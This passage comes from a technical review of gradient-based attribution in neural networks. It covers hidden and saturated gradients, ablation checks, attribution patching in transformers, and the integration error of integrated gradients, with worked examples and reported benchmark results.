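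*WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, applies the same idea to chemistry. It contains 14 hand-built networks, each of which detects one group of atoms, or motif, in real molecules. The networks made no errors on millions of molecules. Each network calculates a score pᵢ for every atom, which is positive only if the atom completes the motif. One version then takes the maximum score, and the other computes ReLU(1 − Π ReLU(1 − pᵢ)), where Π multiplies over all atoms. For a molecule with a single atom, this formula reduces to the clipped ramp.

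They measured how often an atom in the motif outranked an atom outside it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Method | Maximum | Clipped version |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Gradient × input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| IG | 0.971 | 0.999 |

In the clipped version, one atom with a score of 1 or more makes the gradient zero for the whole molecule. (If the score is exactly 1, the function is at a corner, and the zero comes from the software's convention for ReLUs.) With the maximum, if a molecule contains several copies of the motif, the gradient goes to only one of them, and IG has the same problem. The derivative is correct, but the map would mislead a chemist who wanted to find every copy.

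Both sets of artificial networks show that a perfectly accurate model can have useless gradients, but Matuszek and colleagues warn that theirs can't indicate how common these failures are in trained models.

### Comparing the slope with an ablation

A finite-difference test can find a hidden gradient if its step is as large as the change the user cares about. The test for a faulty gradient instead uses the smallest step that rounding allows. If the measured slope matches the derivative for small steps but not for the full change, the derivative is correct but uninformative about that change.

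For a feature or group of features S, with replacement values x′, there are three numbers to compare:

1. Slope × change is the sum of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ over the features in S. It predicts the effect of S as if the function were linear.
2. Deletion replaces S in the original input and measures how far the output falls.
3. Insertion starts from an input made up entirely of replacement values, restores only S, and measures how far the output rises.

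With replacement values of zero, the examples give these results:

| Function and input | Feature | Slope × change | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − exp(−5x) at 1 | x | 0.034 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) at 2 | x | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| max(x₁, x₂ − 1) at (3, 3) | x₁ | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| | x₂ | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1) | either | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x₁ · x₂ at (1, 1) | either | 1 | 1 | 0 |

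Deletion finds the hidden gradient in the first two rows but misses x₂ in the maximum. It also misses both features of min(1, x₁ + x₂), because either one is enough to keep the output at 1. Insertion finds all of these but misses the product, where neither feature has an effect without the other. With two features, the average of deletion and insertion equals the Shapley value, so in the maximum x₁ gets 2 and x₂ gets 1.

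Redundancy is the main reason to delete groups as well as single features. In Hao's counting network, both occlusion and gradient × input gave both a's in aacb a score of zero, because the pattern ab remains when either one is deleted. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* reports that deleting certain components of small transformers together did 14 times the damage expected from deleting them separately. Deleting a single pixel seldom changes anything, because neighboring pixels are so similar.

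Testing every group is infeasible because n features form 2ⁿ groups. For a 224 × 224 image, a practical start is to use the 196 squares of 16 × 16 pixels. Deleting and inserting each square takes 392 forward passes, plus two for the references. It also helps to delete the dark object as one group, the brightest specks as another, and a random set of pixels of the same size as a control. If deleting the object makes the output collapse, and deleting the specks changes it no more than deleting the random set, the map has hidden the object.

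The logit margin is again a good choice of output. Both tests miss a feature that hasn't started to act, as in the log(1 + eᶻ) example, if its replacement value is even further down the flat part of the curve. Finding such a feature requires raising it above its current value.

Sarpong and Commey describe a formal version of this comparison called infidelity, the average squared difference between the change in output an attribution predicts and the actual change. For 1 − exp(−5x) at x = 1, the plain gradient has an infidelity of 0.92 if the test always moves x to 0, but almost zero if the test moves x by only 0.01. Readers therefore need to know the size of the changes to interpret an infidelity score.

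### Plotting the output and gradient along a path

Miglani and colleagues recommend that users of IG plot the model's output and the gradients along the path instead of relying on the final map. The plot needs f(x′ + α(x − x′)) and the norm of the gradient at perhaps 20 to 50 values of α between 0 and 1. For 1 − exp(−5x) with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, a coarse version looks like this:

| α | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
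|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 0.632 | 0.865 | 0.950 | 0.982 | 0.993 |
| Gradient norm | 5 | 1.84 | 0.677 | 0.249 | 0.092 | 0.034 |

When both curves end near a plateau and the gradient norm is close to zero, as here, the input lies in a flat region. Gradient maps from the steep part of the curves are then more informative than the map at the input. In the camera example, maps at low brightness highlighted the camera, and the area above it became prominent only as the brightness rose.

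Miglani and colleagues found a flat output with a large gradient norm in ImageNet classifiers. The features' effects cancel along the path, and IG keeps accumulating noise. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) calls the part of the path where the output rises steeply the decision region, and likewise finds that gradients from there give better maps than gradients from the saturated part. If the output is still rising steeply at α = 1, saturation of the whole output probably isn't causing a blank map, although individual features may still be saturated.

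This plot doesn't show unselected branches. For max(x₁, x₂ − 1), the output rises in a straight line from 0 to 3 and the gradient norm stays at 1. Both look normal, so the plot can't replace the ablations.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A photograph with a black square in it may be unlike anything the network saw in training. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the score may then drop because the image is unfamiliar, not because the missing pixels were important. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know how the model uses a feature in ordinary photographs.

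This objection is less serious when the goal is to find a hidden gradient, because the difference between slope × change and the measured change is a fact about the function even if the altered input is odd. The objection also applies mainly when the score drops, since the drop could come from the missing feature or from the strangeness of the image. If the score stays the same, as it roughly did when the camera's background went black, the strangeness of the image doesn't explain the result, and the remaining possibilities are redundancy or effects that happen to cancel.

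The problem doesn't arise with some inputs. Deleting a letter from one of Hao's strings leaves a valid string, and setting an atom's features to zero in the WOMBAT networks has the same effect as removing the atom. With photographs, it helps to repeat the ablation with several replacements, such as a blurred copy, the average color and a patch from another image. If the output drops with all of them, but not when a control area of the same size is replaced, one odd-looking replacement is unlikely to be the cause.

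Sarpong and Commey describe a stricter alternative called remove-and-retrain. It deletes the top-ranked features from the whole dataset, trains a new model on the altered data, and compares the loss of accuracy with that from random deletions. The new model has been trained on inputs with gaps, but it is a different function and may rely on features that the original didn't use, so the test can't establish whether the original model's gradient was hidden.

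IG has the same weakness, because the points on its path are artificial inputs too. Matuszek and colleagues added redundant layers to one of their networks without changing its answer for any real molecule. IG had ranked the atoms perfectly before the change, but did so for only 7.6% of molecules afterwards. The new layers changed how the network responded to the half-strength atoms along the path, which no real molecule contains. Ablation needs only a few altered inputs, so a person can inspect them.

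## Hidden gradients in transformers

Transformers can hide gradients in all the ways described so far, and two of their standard operations, attention and layer normalization, do so especially often. Most of the research concerns internal components rather than inputs, because researchers want to know which parts of a language model produce a behavior. The same backward pass computes the gradients for both, so whatever hides a component's gradient can also hide the gradient of a word or image patch that acts through it.

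### Attention, normalization and patching

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image, and keeps a vector for each. Attention moves information between these vectors. It computes a query, a key and a value from each vector. The dot product of one token's query with another's key gives an attention score, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight, so the scores determine which tokens the information comes from and the values determine its content. Each layer has several of these attention heads and a small ordinary network called an MLP.

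Every head and MLP adds its output to the running vector at its position. Before the next head or MLP receives that vector, layer normalization subtracts the mean of its entries and divides by their standard deviation. This keeps the entries in a manageable range no matter how much the earlier heads and MLPs have added.

Attribution patching is a cheap estimate of activation patching, which swaps one component's activation for the one it has on another prompt and measures the change in the output. One might take a prompt about Barcelona, where the model should answer "Spain", and swap in one head's output from the same prompt about Beijing. Each swap needs its own forward pass, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching estimates every effect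 from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (h′ − h) · ∂M/∂h

Here h is the component's activation on the original prompt, h′ is its activation on the other prompt, and M is the output to explain. The formula is the "slope × change" from the ablation tests, applied to a component instead of a pixel.

### Saturated attention

Let s₁, s₂, … be the attention scores at one position, a₁, a₂, … the weights, and gₖ the derivative of the output M with respect to aₖ.

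1. The softmax is aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ). By the quotient rule, ∂aⱼ/∂sⱼ = aⱼ − aⱼ² = aⱼ(1 − aⱼ).
2. For any other position k, only the denominator depends on sⱼ, so ∂aₖ/∂sⱼ = −aⱼaₖ.
3. The chain rule gives ∂M/∂sⱼ = aⱼ(1 − aⱼ)gⱼ − Σ aⱼaₖgₖ, summing over k ≠ j.
4. Because 1 − aⱼ is the sum of the other weights, this equals aⱼ Σ aₖ(gⱼ − gₖ), again over k ≠ j.

When an attention weight a is 0.99, its derivative with respect to its score, a(1 − a), is 0.0099, so only about 1% of the gradient at the weight reaches the score. The same factor shrinks the gradient of a confident output probability, but the user can avoid this by explaining the logit margin instead. Choosing a different output doesn't remove the attention softmax, because it is inside the model.

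An attention head that gives weights of 0.99 and 0.01 to two positions with values 1 and 0 outputs 0.99. If the first position's attention score is 9.19 lower on another prompt, the weights reverse and the output falls by 0.98. Attribution patching multiplies 9.19 by the derivative of the output with respect to that score, 0.0099, and predicts a fall of only 0.09. The derivative with respect to the first position's value is its weight, 0.99. Saturated attention therefore hides the effect of the queries and keys that direct a head to a position, but not the effect of the information the head copies from there.

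Kramár and colleagues looked for such misses in Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured the real effect of swapping each query, key, value and head output at each token, and compared its rank with the rank from attribution patching. Attribution patching gave low ranks to many queries and keys with large effects, often those whose swap greatly changed an attention weight. Their fix recomputes the softmax with the swapped query or key and uses the gradient only from the attention weights onward. In the two-position example, this gives the correct value of 0.98. Applying the fix to all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

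They also found misses caused by a component's effects along different paths partly cancelling. Suppose a component's direct effect on the output is 1.00 and its indirect effect, through later layers, is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is only 0.01. Their remedy repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. The three largest misses it corrected were neurons whose direct effects were 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times their total effects. The first two ratios fit cancellation between direct and indirect effects, but the third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been among its indirect paths. Averaging over many prompt pairs also reduces the problem, because the cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompts.

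### How normalization shrinks attributions

Multiplying a vector x by a positive number c doesn't change its layer-normalized version, apart from the effect of a tiny constant ε that prevents division by zero. The derivative of any output entry y with respect to c is therefore nearly zero. By the chain rule, this derivative at c = 1 is Σ xᵢ · ∂y/∂xᵢ, which is the sum of the gradient × input attributions. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) proves that this sum approaches zero as ε does. Single entries of x can still have large attributions, but the positive and negative ones must nearly cancel.

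The effect is easy to see with a simpler normalization that divides a vector by its length. Suppose components A and B each add 5 to the entry that carries a signal, and the vector's only other entry is 1. The normalized signal is 10/√101 ≈ 0.995.

| | A | B | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual fall when removed | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.995 |
| Gradient × contribution | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
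| The same, with the length held constant | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.995 |

Without A, the vector is shorter, so the division enlarges B's contribution and almost restores the signal. The gradient correctly measures the effect of small changes, and removing either component alone has very little effect. Only removing both shows that together they produce the whole signal.

Interpretability researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it in attention heads across different models and the whole range of their training text, and identified layer normalization as one mechanism. The paper measured only the heads' direct effects on the output.

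LibraGrad changes only the backward pass. It treats the denominator (as in the last row of the table), the attention weights and the gates inside activation functions as constants, and it halves the gradient wherever two branches multiply. Mehri and colleagues tested it on image models by covering the highest-ranked parts of 1,000 ImageNet pictures and scoring how quickly accuracy fell. Averaged over seven models, gradient × input scored 30.7 with ordinary gradients and 45.1 with LibraGrad, while a random order scored 25.4. FullGrad+, which adds up gradient × input and bias terms over all layers, rose from 40.6 to 64.2. LibraGrad also helped on MLP-Mixer, an image model without attention, so attention can't be the only source of the problem.

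To find out which change mattered most, they restored the ordinary gradient in one kind of operation at a time, using FullGrad+ on a model called EVA2-S:

| Operations with ordinary gradients | Score |
|---|---|
| None (full LibraGrad) | 71.7 |
| Activation gates | 71.6 |
| Multiplied branches | 67.0 |
| Attention | 65.2 |
| Layer normalization | 49.9 |
| Attention and layer normalization | 61.2 |
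| All | 48.0 |

They conclude that layer normalization is the most important factor. The result is clear for this model, but the table doesn't show how much of the harm comes from each change, because the changes interact. Restoring ordinary gradients in both attention and normalization did less harm than restoring them in normalization alone.

### Components that hide one another

Attention can hide a gradient even when no weight is close to 1. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on positions with values 1, 1 and 0. Lowering one of the two high scores moves weight to the other position, which holds the same value, so the output stays at 1. For the weights of 0.5, a(1 − a) is 0.25, its maximum, so the softmax isn't saturated. The derivative is zero because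 gⱼ − gₖ is zero for the two positions that share the weight.

They call this attention self-repair. To see how common it is, they took the most important 1% of attention weights in seven language models and looked for cases where at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal values of g. They found such cases in every input, with averages ranging from 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset.

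Their method, GIM, computes the softmax derivative in the backward pass as though the scores were half as large (a temperature of 2). This spreads the weight over more positions, including some with different values, so the differences no longer all vanish. The following numbers, worked out for this example, use scores of 4, 4 and 0 and the same values of 1, 1 and 0. Each high score falls by 8:

| | One score | Both scores |
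|---|---|---|
| Actual fall in the output | 0.009 | 0.956 |
| Slope × change, ordinary gradient | 0.036 | 0.072 |
| Slope × change, softmax at temperature 2 | 0.119 | 0.237 |

The altered gradient is closer to the joint effect, though it recovers only a quarter of that effect. It is further from the effect of changing one score alone.

GIM also holds the normalization denominator constant and halves gradients at multiplications. Edin and colleagues tested it on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which keeps a model's highest-ranked connections, replaces the rest with activations from another prompt, and measures how much of the behavior remains. GIM averaged 2.13 over four language models, compared with 1.56 for attribution patching with integrated gradients, 0.93 for plain attribution patching and 0.27 for a random ranking. The score can exceed 1 because a reduced model may favor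 the right answer more strongly than the full model does. On a second metric, which ignores the signs of the attributions, GIM did about as well as attribution patching with integrated gradients.

The softmax change contributed least to these gains, judging by a test on word attributions. GIM scored 0.69 with the language model Llama-3.2-1B on yes-or-no questions. It scored 0.68 without the softmax change, 0.45 without the halving, and 0.36 without the constant denominator. With a few exceptions, the softmax change had an effect of the same order of magnitude on other models and datasets. So although attention self-repair is common, correcting it improves attributions much less than correcting the other two operations.

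Whole components can be redundant too. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* trained small transformers, with 16 heads and four MLPs, to reverse or sort lists of three to seven integers, and tested them on lists of eight to eleven. It ranked the 20 components by gradient size and by how much accuracy fell when a component's activation was replaced with an average. The rank correlation between these two measures was 0.72 for reversing and 0.27 for sorting. Across ten training runs on sorting, it ranged from −0.18 to 0.64, so a single run would have been unreliable.

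Redundancy had the opposite effect on the gradient here. Certain early heads had large gradients, but removing one of them lowered accuracy by only 3.1 percentage points on average. Removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points. The 14-fold ratio mentioned earlier is the second figure divided by the first. Each group had at least two heads, so the joint loss is at most about seven times the sum of the separate losses, which is still a large excess.

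The paper describes these heads as overrated by the gradient, but the joint result suggests that single ablations understated their importance. On sorting, removing the two most "overrated" components did more damage than removing the two most "underrated" ones (25.4 points against 13.9). The study also used an unusual gradient measure. It measured how the training loss responds to a component's weights, with no sign and no difference between activations, so the low correlation is weak evidence about attribution patching.

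### Errors from the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, locate most of the error after the patched component. For a change δ = h′ − h, a Taylor expansion gives

actual effect = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

where H, the Hessian, holds the second derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. Attribution patching keeps only ∇M · δ. The next term depends on how the whole remaining network bends as the activation changes. For MLP neurons, they compared this curvature with that of the neuron's own activation function. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimate with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%.

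Their correction adds the missing term. Differentiating the product of the gradient and δ gives Hδ without computing the whole Hessian, and takes one extra backward pass. When the change is large, the method splits it into steps and applies the correction at each. In the two-position attention example, the actual fall is 0.98. The gradient alone gives 0.09, one corrected step gives 0.50, and five corrected steps give 0.99.

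Tests of the method used language models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects. In the names task, the model must work out which of two people received something.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One corrected step | Five corrected steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
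| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 54.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | 30.6 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 34.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 77.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | 89.5 |

The correction works very well for GPT-2 and Llama on names. For Pythia, a single step overshoots and more than doubles the error. On the factual tasks, most of the error remains even after five steps. For a smooth function, enough steps would reproduce the real effect exactly, so either the output changes very sharply along the way or something besides curvature causes the remaining error. These rows weakly support the general claim that downstream curvature causes most of the error.

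A gradient estimate may also be unreliable when the missing term is large relative to it, as measured by the ratio ½|δᵀHδ| / |∇M · δ|. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. It also flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those flags were correct, but this is good enough for choosing which components to check. One GPT-2 head with a ratio of 1.32 ranked 7th by its real effect on the names task but 27th by attribution patching. The correction moved it up to 12th.

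### Whether the findings conflict

The studies name different main causes, but they also measured different things:

| Study | What received a score | Standard of comparison | Main cause named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kramár and colleagues | Queries, keys, values, head outputs, neurons | Swapping one at a time | Saturated attention; opposed paths |
| Mehri and colleagues | Image patches | Covering patches in ranked order | Layer normalization |
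| Edin and colleagues | Connections between components; words | Keeping or removing ranked groups | Attention self-repair |
| *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* | Heads and MLPs, by weight gradient | Removing one at a time | Redundant components |
| Zhang and Wang | Head outputs, neurons, MLP outputs | Swapping one at a time | Curvature of later layers |

Saturated attention and downstream curvature are compatible explanations. Zhang and Wang swapped the outputs of heads, which come after the head's own softmax, so saturation in that softmax couldn't cause any error. It can cause error when queries or keys are swapped, because they come before the softmax. A saturated head in a later layer is also part of the downstream response. Zhang and Wang explained the log-probability of the right word, which adds some curvature because it passes through the output softmax. Explaining a difference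 between two logits would avoid that added curvature.

GIM more than doubled the benchmark score of attribution patching but was less accurate in 12 of Zhang and Wang's 13 comparisons. The small example with scores of 4, 4 and 0 shows how both results can be true. GIM is meant to estimate the effect of changing several things together, while Zhang and Wang measured the effect of changing one. They say their result doesn't invalidate GIM for its intended use.

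The papers' results on normalization agree more than their headline claims do. Holding the denominator constant was the most useful change for image patches in EVA2-S, and in most of Edin and colleagues' tests on words it mattered far more than the softmax change. Normalization therefore seems to be a more important cause than the attention softmax for attributions to the input. Nobody has shown the same for queries and keys, where saturation has the most direct effect.

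*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compared the component rankings of many methods on the same benchmark, using four language models. Its own method leaves the model unchanged and trains a score for each component, so that the model still gives its original answer when only the highest-scoring components keep their own activations. The number of components kept varies at random during training. The method scored 5.6 on the benchmark's hidden test, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The weaker gradient methods disagreed with it about MLPs but not about attention heads. Single swaps, a randomized form of integrated gradients and one altered backward pass gave rankings close to its own. MLPs are therefore the better place to start when checking a gradient ranking by ablation. The attention softmax may still contribute to the disagreement, because an MLP's gradient may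 pass through attention in later layers.

Gradient estimates often agree well with ablation despite these problems. Kramár and colleagues found that plain attribution patching identified important components with less computation than every other approximation they tried, such as patching random groups. Their corrected version missed a small minority of components, and performance was only somewhat worse when the two prompts were unrelated. In Zhang and Wang's tests, attribution patching recovered 95% of the 20 most important GPT-2 heads on the names task, and its error on a number-comparison task with Gemma-2-2B was 7.4%.

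Attribution patching can rank components well even when it gets the sizes of their effects wrong. Across all heads, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between attribution patching and real patching ranged from 0.35 to 0.72. The highest value was for Gemma-2-2B on facts, where the error in size was 52%. Attribution patching is thus a reasonable way to make a shortlist, and real patching of the shortlisted components removes the false positives. Finding important components that the shortlist missed takes more work. Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of the remaining components to put a statistical upper limit on the largest effect they could have missed.

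### What an altered backward pass gives up

GIM and LibraGrad belong to a family of methods that change the backward pass and leave the model's predictions alone. Two others are RelP, which uses nearly the same rules as LibraGrad, and AttnLRP, the altered pass that agreed with Arora and colleagues' ranking. Their rules differ mainly in how they treat attention:

| Operation | LibraGrad and RelP | AttnLRP | GIM |
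|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization denominator | Constant | Constant | Constant |
| Attention softmax | Constant weights | Ordinary derivative | Derivative at temperature 2 |
| Gate in the activation function | Constant | Constant | Ordinary derivative |
| Product of two branches | Half the gradient | Half the gradient | Half the gradient |

LibraGrad and RelP remove the gradient path through queries and keys, while GIM strengthens it. A word whose only role in an attention head is to direct attention to another word can therefore receive zero attribution through that head under LibraGrad and a large attribution under GIM. Edin and colleagues object that treating attention weights as constants discards information that may be crucial. LibraGrad's good results on images don't rule this out, because covering an image patch removes both its value and its key.

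The altered result is no longer the model's derivative. In the earlier example of x² computed as x · x, gradient × input at x = 3 gives 18, twice the output of 9. Halving the gradient from 6 to 3 makes the attribution equal the output, but 3 is the same wrong derivative that accidentally detaching a copy of x produced. Raising x by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.06, not by the 0.03 implied by the altered gradient.

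As with DeepLIFT, the score can depend on how a developer wrote the model. If the code calls a squaring function instead of multiplying x by itself, there is no product to halve, and the attribution goes back to 18. Edin and colleagues also point out that halving assumes a change affects both branches equally, but one component's output may feed mainly into the queries rather than the keys.

Finite differences can check a model's ordinary gradient before the backward pass is altered, but they can't check the altered pass, just as they can't check DeepLIFT. When LibraGrad is combined with FullGrad, it can be checked by adding up the attributions of the inputs and biases, which should sum to the output. Over 100 images, Mehri and colleagues measured an average error of 11.0 in this sum with ordinary gradients and 0.0 with LibraGrad. GIM has no equivalent check, because the gradient that still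 flows through its softmax and activation functions doesn't preserve the total.

The choice of method depends on the change the user has in mind. In the normalization example, holding the length constant attributes 0.498 to component A, although removing A alone lowers the signal by only 0.014. The attribution is a sensible measure of A's share of the joint effect of A and B, but it poorly predicts the effect of removing only A. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes every change affects all the interacting attention scores, which may be false for some inputs and models. Removing the component alone, and then together with its likely substitutes, tests that assumption directly.

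## Checking the error of path integrals

IG recovers many hidden gradients, but software approximates its integral with a finite sum. With too few points, the sum is inaccurate and the map can look speckled. Saturated stretches of the path can also cause speckle, even when the sum is accurate.

### Where the points go

The earlier function f = 1 − exp(−5x) has an exact attribution of 0.993 for a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The simplest rule, a right-hand Riemann sum, cuts the path into equal steps and averages the slopes at the ends of the steps. With five steps the slopes are 1.839, 0.677, 0.249, 0.092 and 0.034, and their average is 0.578. This is far too small because the slope at the end of each step is lower than the step's average slope. Using the slope at the middle of each step instead gives 0.953.

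All of these results use five gradient evaluations:

| Rule | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Right-hand points | 0.578 | −42% |
| Left-hand points | 1.571 | +58% |
| Trapezoid | 1.119 | +13% |
| Midpoints | 0.953 | −4% |
| Gauss–Legendre | 0.99326 | −0.0002% |
| Right-hand points, four steps below 0.5 and one above | 0.678 | −32% |
| Midpoints, four steps below 0.5 and one above | 0.962 | −3% |

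The trapezoid rule averages the slopes at the two ends of each step, so five points make four steps. Gauss–Legendre uses unevenly spaced points with unequal weights, and with K points it integrates every polynomial of degree up to 2K − 1 exactly. *A Scalable Nonparametric Continuous-Time Survival Model through Numerical Quadrature* (2026) notes that the accuracy of Gauss–Legendre depends on how smooth the function is.

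Doubling the number of steps roughly halves the right-hand error (42%, 23% and 12% for 5, 10 and 20 steps) and quarters the midpoint error (4%, 1% and 0.3%). An error below 5% requires 50 right-hand points but only 5 midpoints. The trapezoid error also falls with the square of the number of steps. *Joint neural inference of dynamics and noise covariance for SDEs* (2026) derives the standard bound on this error, which is M/(12m²) for a path of length 1 with m steps, where M is the largest second derivative of the function being integrated.

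ReLU networks violate the smoothness assumption because the slope of a logit jumps whenever the path crosses a corner. On the clipped ramp 1 − ReLU(1 − x) from 0 to 3, the exact attribution is 1, but five Gauss–Legendre points give 1.07 and five midpoints give 1.2. Captum's default of 50 Gauss–Legendre points is sensible, but the rule's near-perfect result on the exponential does not show how accurate it will be on a ReLU classifier.

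One way to avoid integration error is to design the network so that the integration rule is exact. *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses polynomials in place of the activations and normalization of a graph network (a network whose inputs are linked nodes, such as the atoms of a molecule). Each of the network's L blocks at most doubles the polynomial's degree, so the slope along the path has degree at most 2ᴸ − 1, and 2ᴸ⁻¹ Gauss–Legendre points integrate it exactly. With four blocks, eight points reduced the error to the rounding limit of fp32. The altered network was less accurate than the original on four of five datasets, but by less than one percentage point. The guarantee doesn't cover ReLUs, softmax or attention, so it doesn't help with an existing classifier.

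### Uneven steps

Putting more points where the gradient changes fastest can still help with an existing classifier. *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI* (Bhat and Raychowdhury, 2023) divides the path into a few equal intervals, measures the class probability at their borders, and gives each interval a number of steps proportional to the square root of the change in probability. Making the number proportional to the change itself left the flat intervals with almost no steps. On Inception-v3, the square-root method took 2.7 times fewer steps than uniform spacing to reach a residual of 0.02 and 3.6 times fewer to reach 0.005.

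The comparison may make the method look better than it is. The paper's IG formula adds m + 1 terms but divides by m, which gives 1.578 on the exponential with m = 5. If the paper's code does the same, a better rule with even steps would have achieved some of the saving. The method's criterion for placing points also uses only the output, so a stretch where the output is flat gets few points even if the gradients of individual pixels vary wildly there.

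Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, avoid that weakness by measuring how fast each pixel's gradient changes. The error of a left-hand sum is at most about

½ Σ |g′(αₖ)| (αₖ₊₁ − αₖ)²

where g is the function being integrated. They estimate |g′|, averaged over all pixels, from 200 images, choose the points that minimize the bound, and reuse them for every other image. For IG on Inception-v3, the gradients change fastest at about a tenth of full brightness, where the object first becomes visible.

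They also tested BlurIG, a variant whose path sharpens a blurred copy of the image instead of brightening a black one. The table gives the average residual as a share of the change in output:

| Method | 16 points | 32 points | 64 points | 128 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, even steps | 71% | 37% | 17% | 6.6% |
| IG, optimized steps | 40% | 22% | 12% | 6.5% |
| BlurIG, even steps | 89% | 55% | 27% | 11% |
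| BlurIG, optimized steps | 27% | 12% | 5.8% | 4.1% |

For BlurIG, 16 optimized points do as well as 64 evenly spaced ones. For IG, the gain is smaller and disappears by 128 points. The comparison doesn't include the midpoint rule or Gauss–Legendre quadrature with even a modest number of points, so it doesn't show that optimized steps are the best use of the same amount of computation.

Adding points barely reduced Guided IG's residual, which was still 61% at 128 points. Its path depends on where the software samples it, so adding points changes the path as well as the accuracy of the sum. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem with another bent path in *Causal Integrated Gradients*. They route the path along known causal links between features and have to estimate its derivative by finite differences. They warn that the error in this estimate compounds with the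 error of the sum when the points are sparse.

### What the completeness residual measures

For IG, the completeness residual equals the numerical integration error summed over all features. Feng and colleagues prove this for Riemann sums.

1. Let wₖ be the weight of the point αₖ. The computed attribution is Aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) Σₖ wₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the derivative taken at αₖ.
2. Adding up the features first, the chain rule turns Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂f/∂xᵢ into the slope of the output along the path. The attributions therefore sum to Σₖ wₖ f′(αₖ), where f′ is that slope.
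3. The exact integral of f′ is f(x) − f(x′). Subtracting it leaves the residual on one side and the integration error for f′ on the other.

The argument works for any rule that uses the same points and weights for every feature, including Gauss–Legendre. It assumes correct gradients. If the code drops part of the gradient, the residual levels off at a nonzero value however many points the sum has. In the earlier example of x² computed with a detached copy of x, IG from 0 to 3 approaches 4.5 instead of 9. (For DeepLIFT, an unregistered layer can leave a similar residual.)

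A residual of zero shows only that the errors sum to zero. If the true attributions of two features are 0.6 and 0.4 and the computed ones are 0.8 and 0.2, the errors are +0.2 and −0.2, and the residual is zero. Swain and Singhi point out that the residual is a lower limit on the sum of the absolute errors.

Errors in different features' attributions can cancel in the residual without any coincidence. Take f = 1 − exp(−5x₁) + exp(−5x₂) + x₃, with every feature going from 0 to 1. The exact attributions are 0.993, −0.993 and 1. Five right-hand points give 0.578, −0.578 and 1, so two of the three are 42% too small in magnitude. The residual is still zero at every step count because the first two errors always cancel. Features with opposing effects are common on flat stretches, where the residual is least informative.

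### How many steps are enough

The customary tolerance is 5% of the change in output, which Swain and Singhi trace to the original IG paper. By that standard, even 128 points were too few for the average Inception-v3 image. A small residual can also be a large percentage of the change in output when the output hardly changes between the baseline and the input. Suppose the positive attributions add up to 20 and the negative ones to −19, and the exact total is 1.2. The residual of 0.2 is 17% of the change in output but only 0.5% of the total size of the attributions. Both percentages are worth recording.

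A more direct test is to double the number of steps until the map itself stops changing. The relative change is ‖A₂ₘ − Aₘ‖ / ‖A₂ₘ‖, where Aₘ is the raw map with m steps. In the three-feature example, going from 5 to 10 right-hand points changes the map by 18%, although both residuals are zero. Correlation between the two maps is a less strict test, because it stays at 1 if every attribution in one map is too small by the same factor.

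Both tests are needed. Hao's bracket network, for which IG returned only zeros, would pass the doubling test if both sums missed the jump in the output, but the residual would then equal the entire change in output. A practical rule is to stop adding steps when the residual is below 5% and doubling changes the map by less than a few percent, and to check the brightest pixels separately if the conclusion depends on them.

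The number of steps needed varies widely. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) compared maps for the image classifier AlexNet with 300-step versions and found that 128 steps were enough. For the language models Falcon, Llama and Mistral, *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) found that the residual changed little beyond about 500 steps. Qwen converged more slowly, and the study used 1,000.

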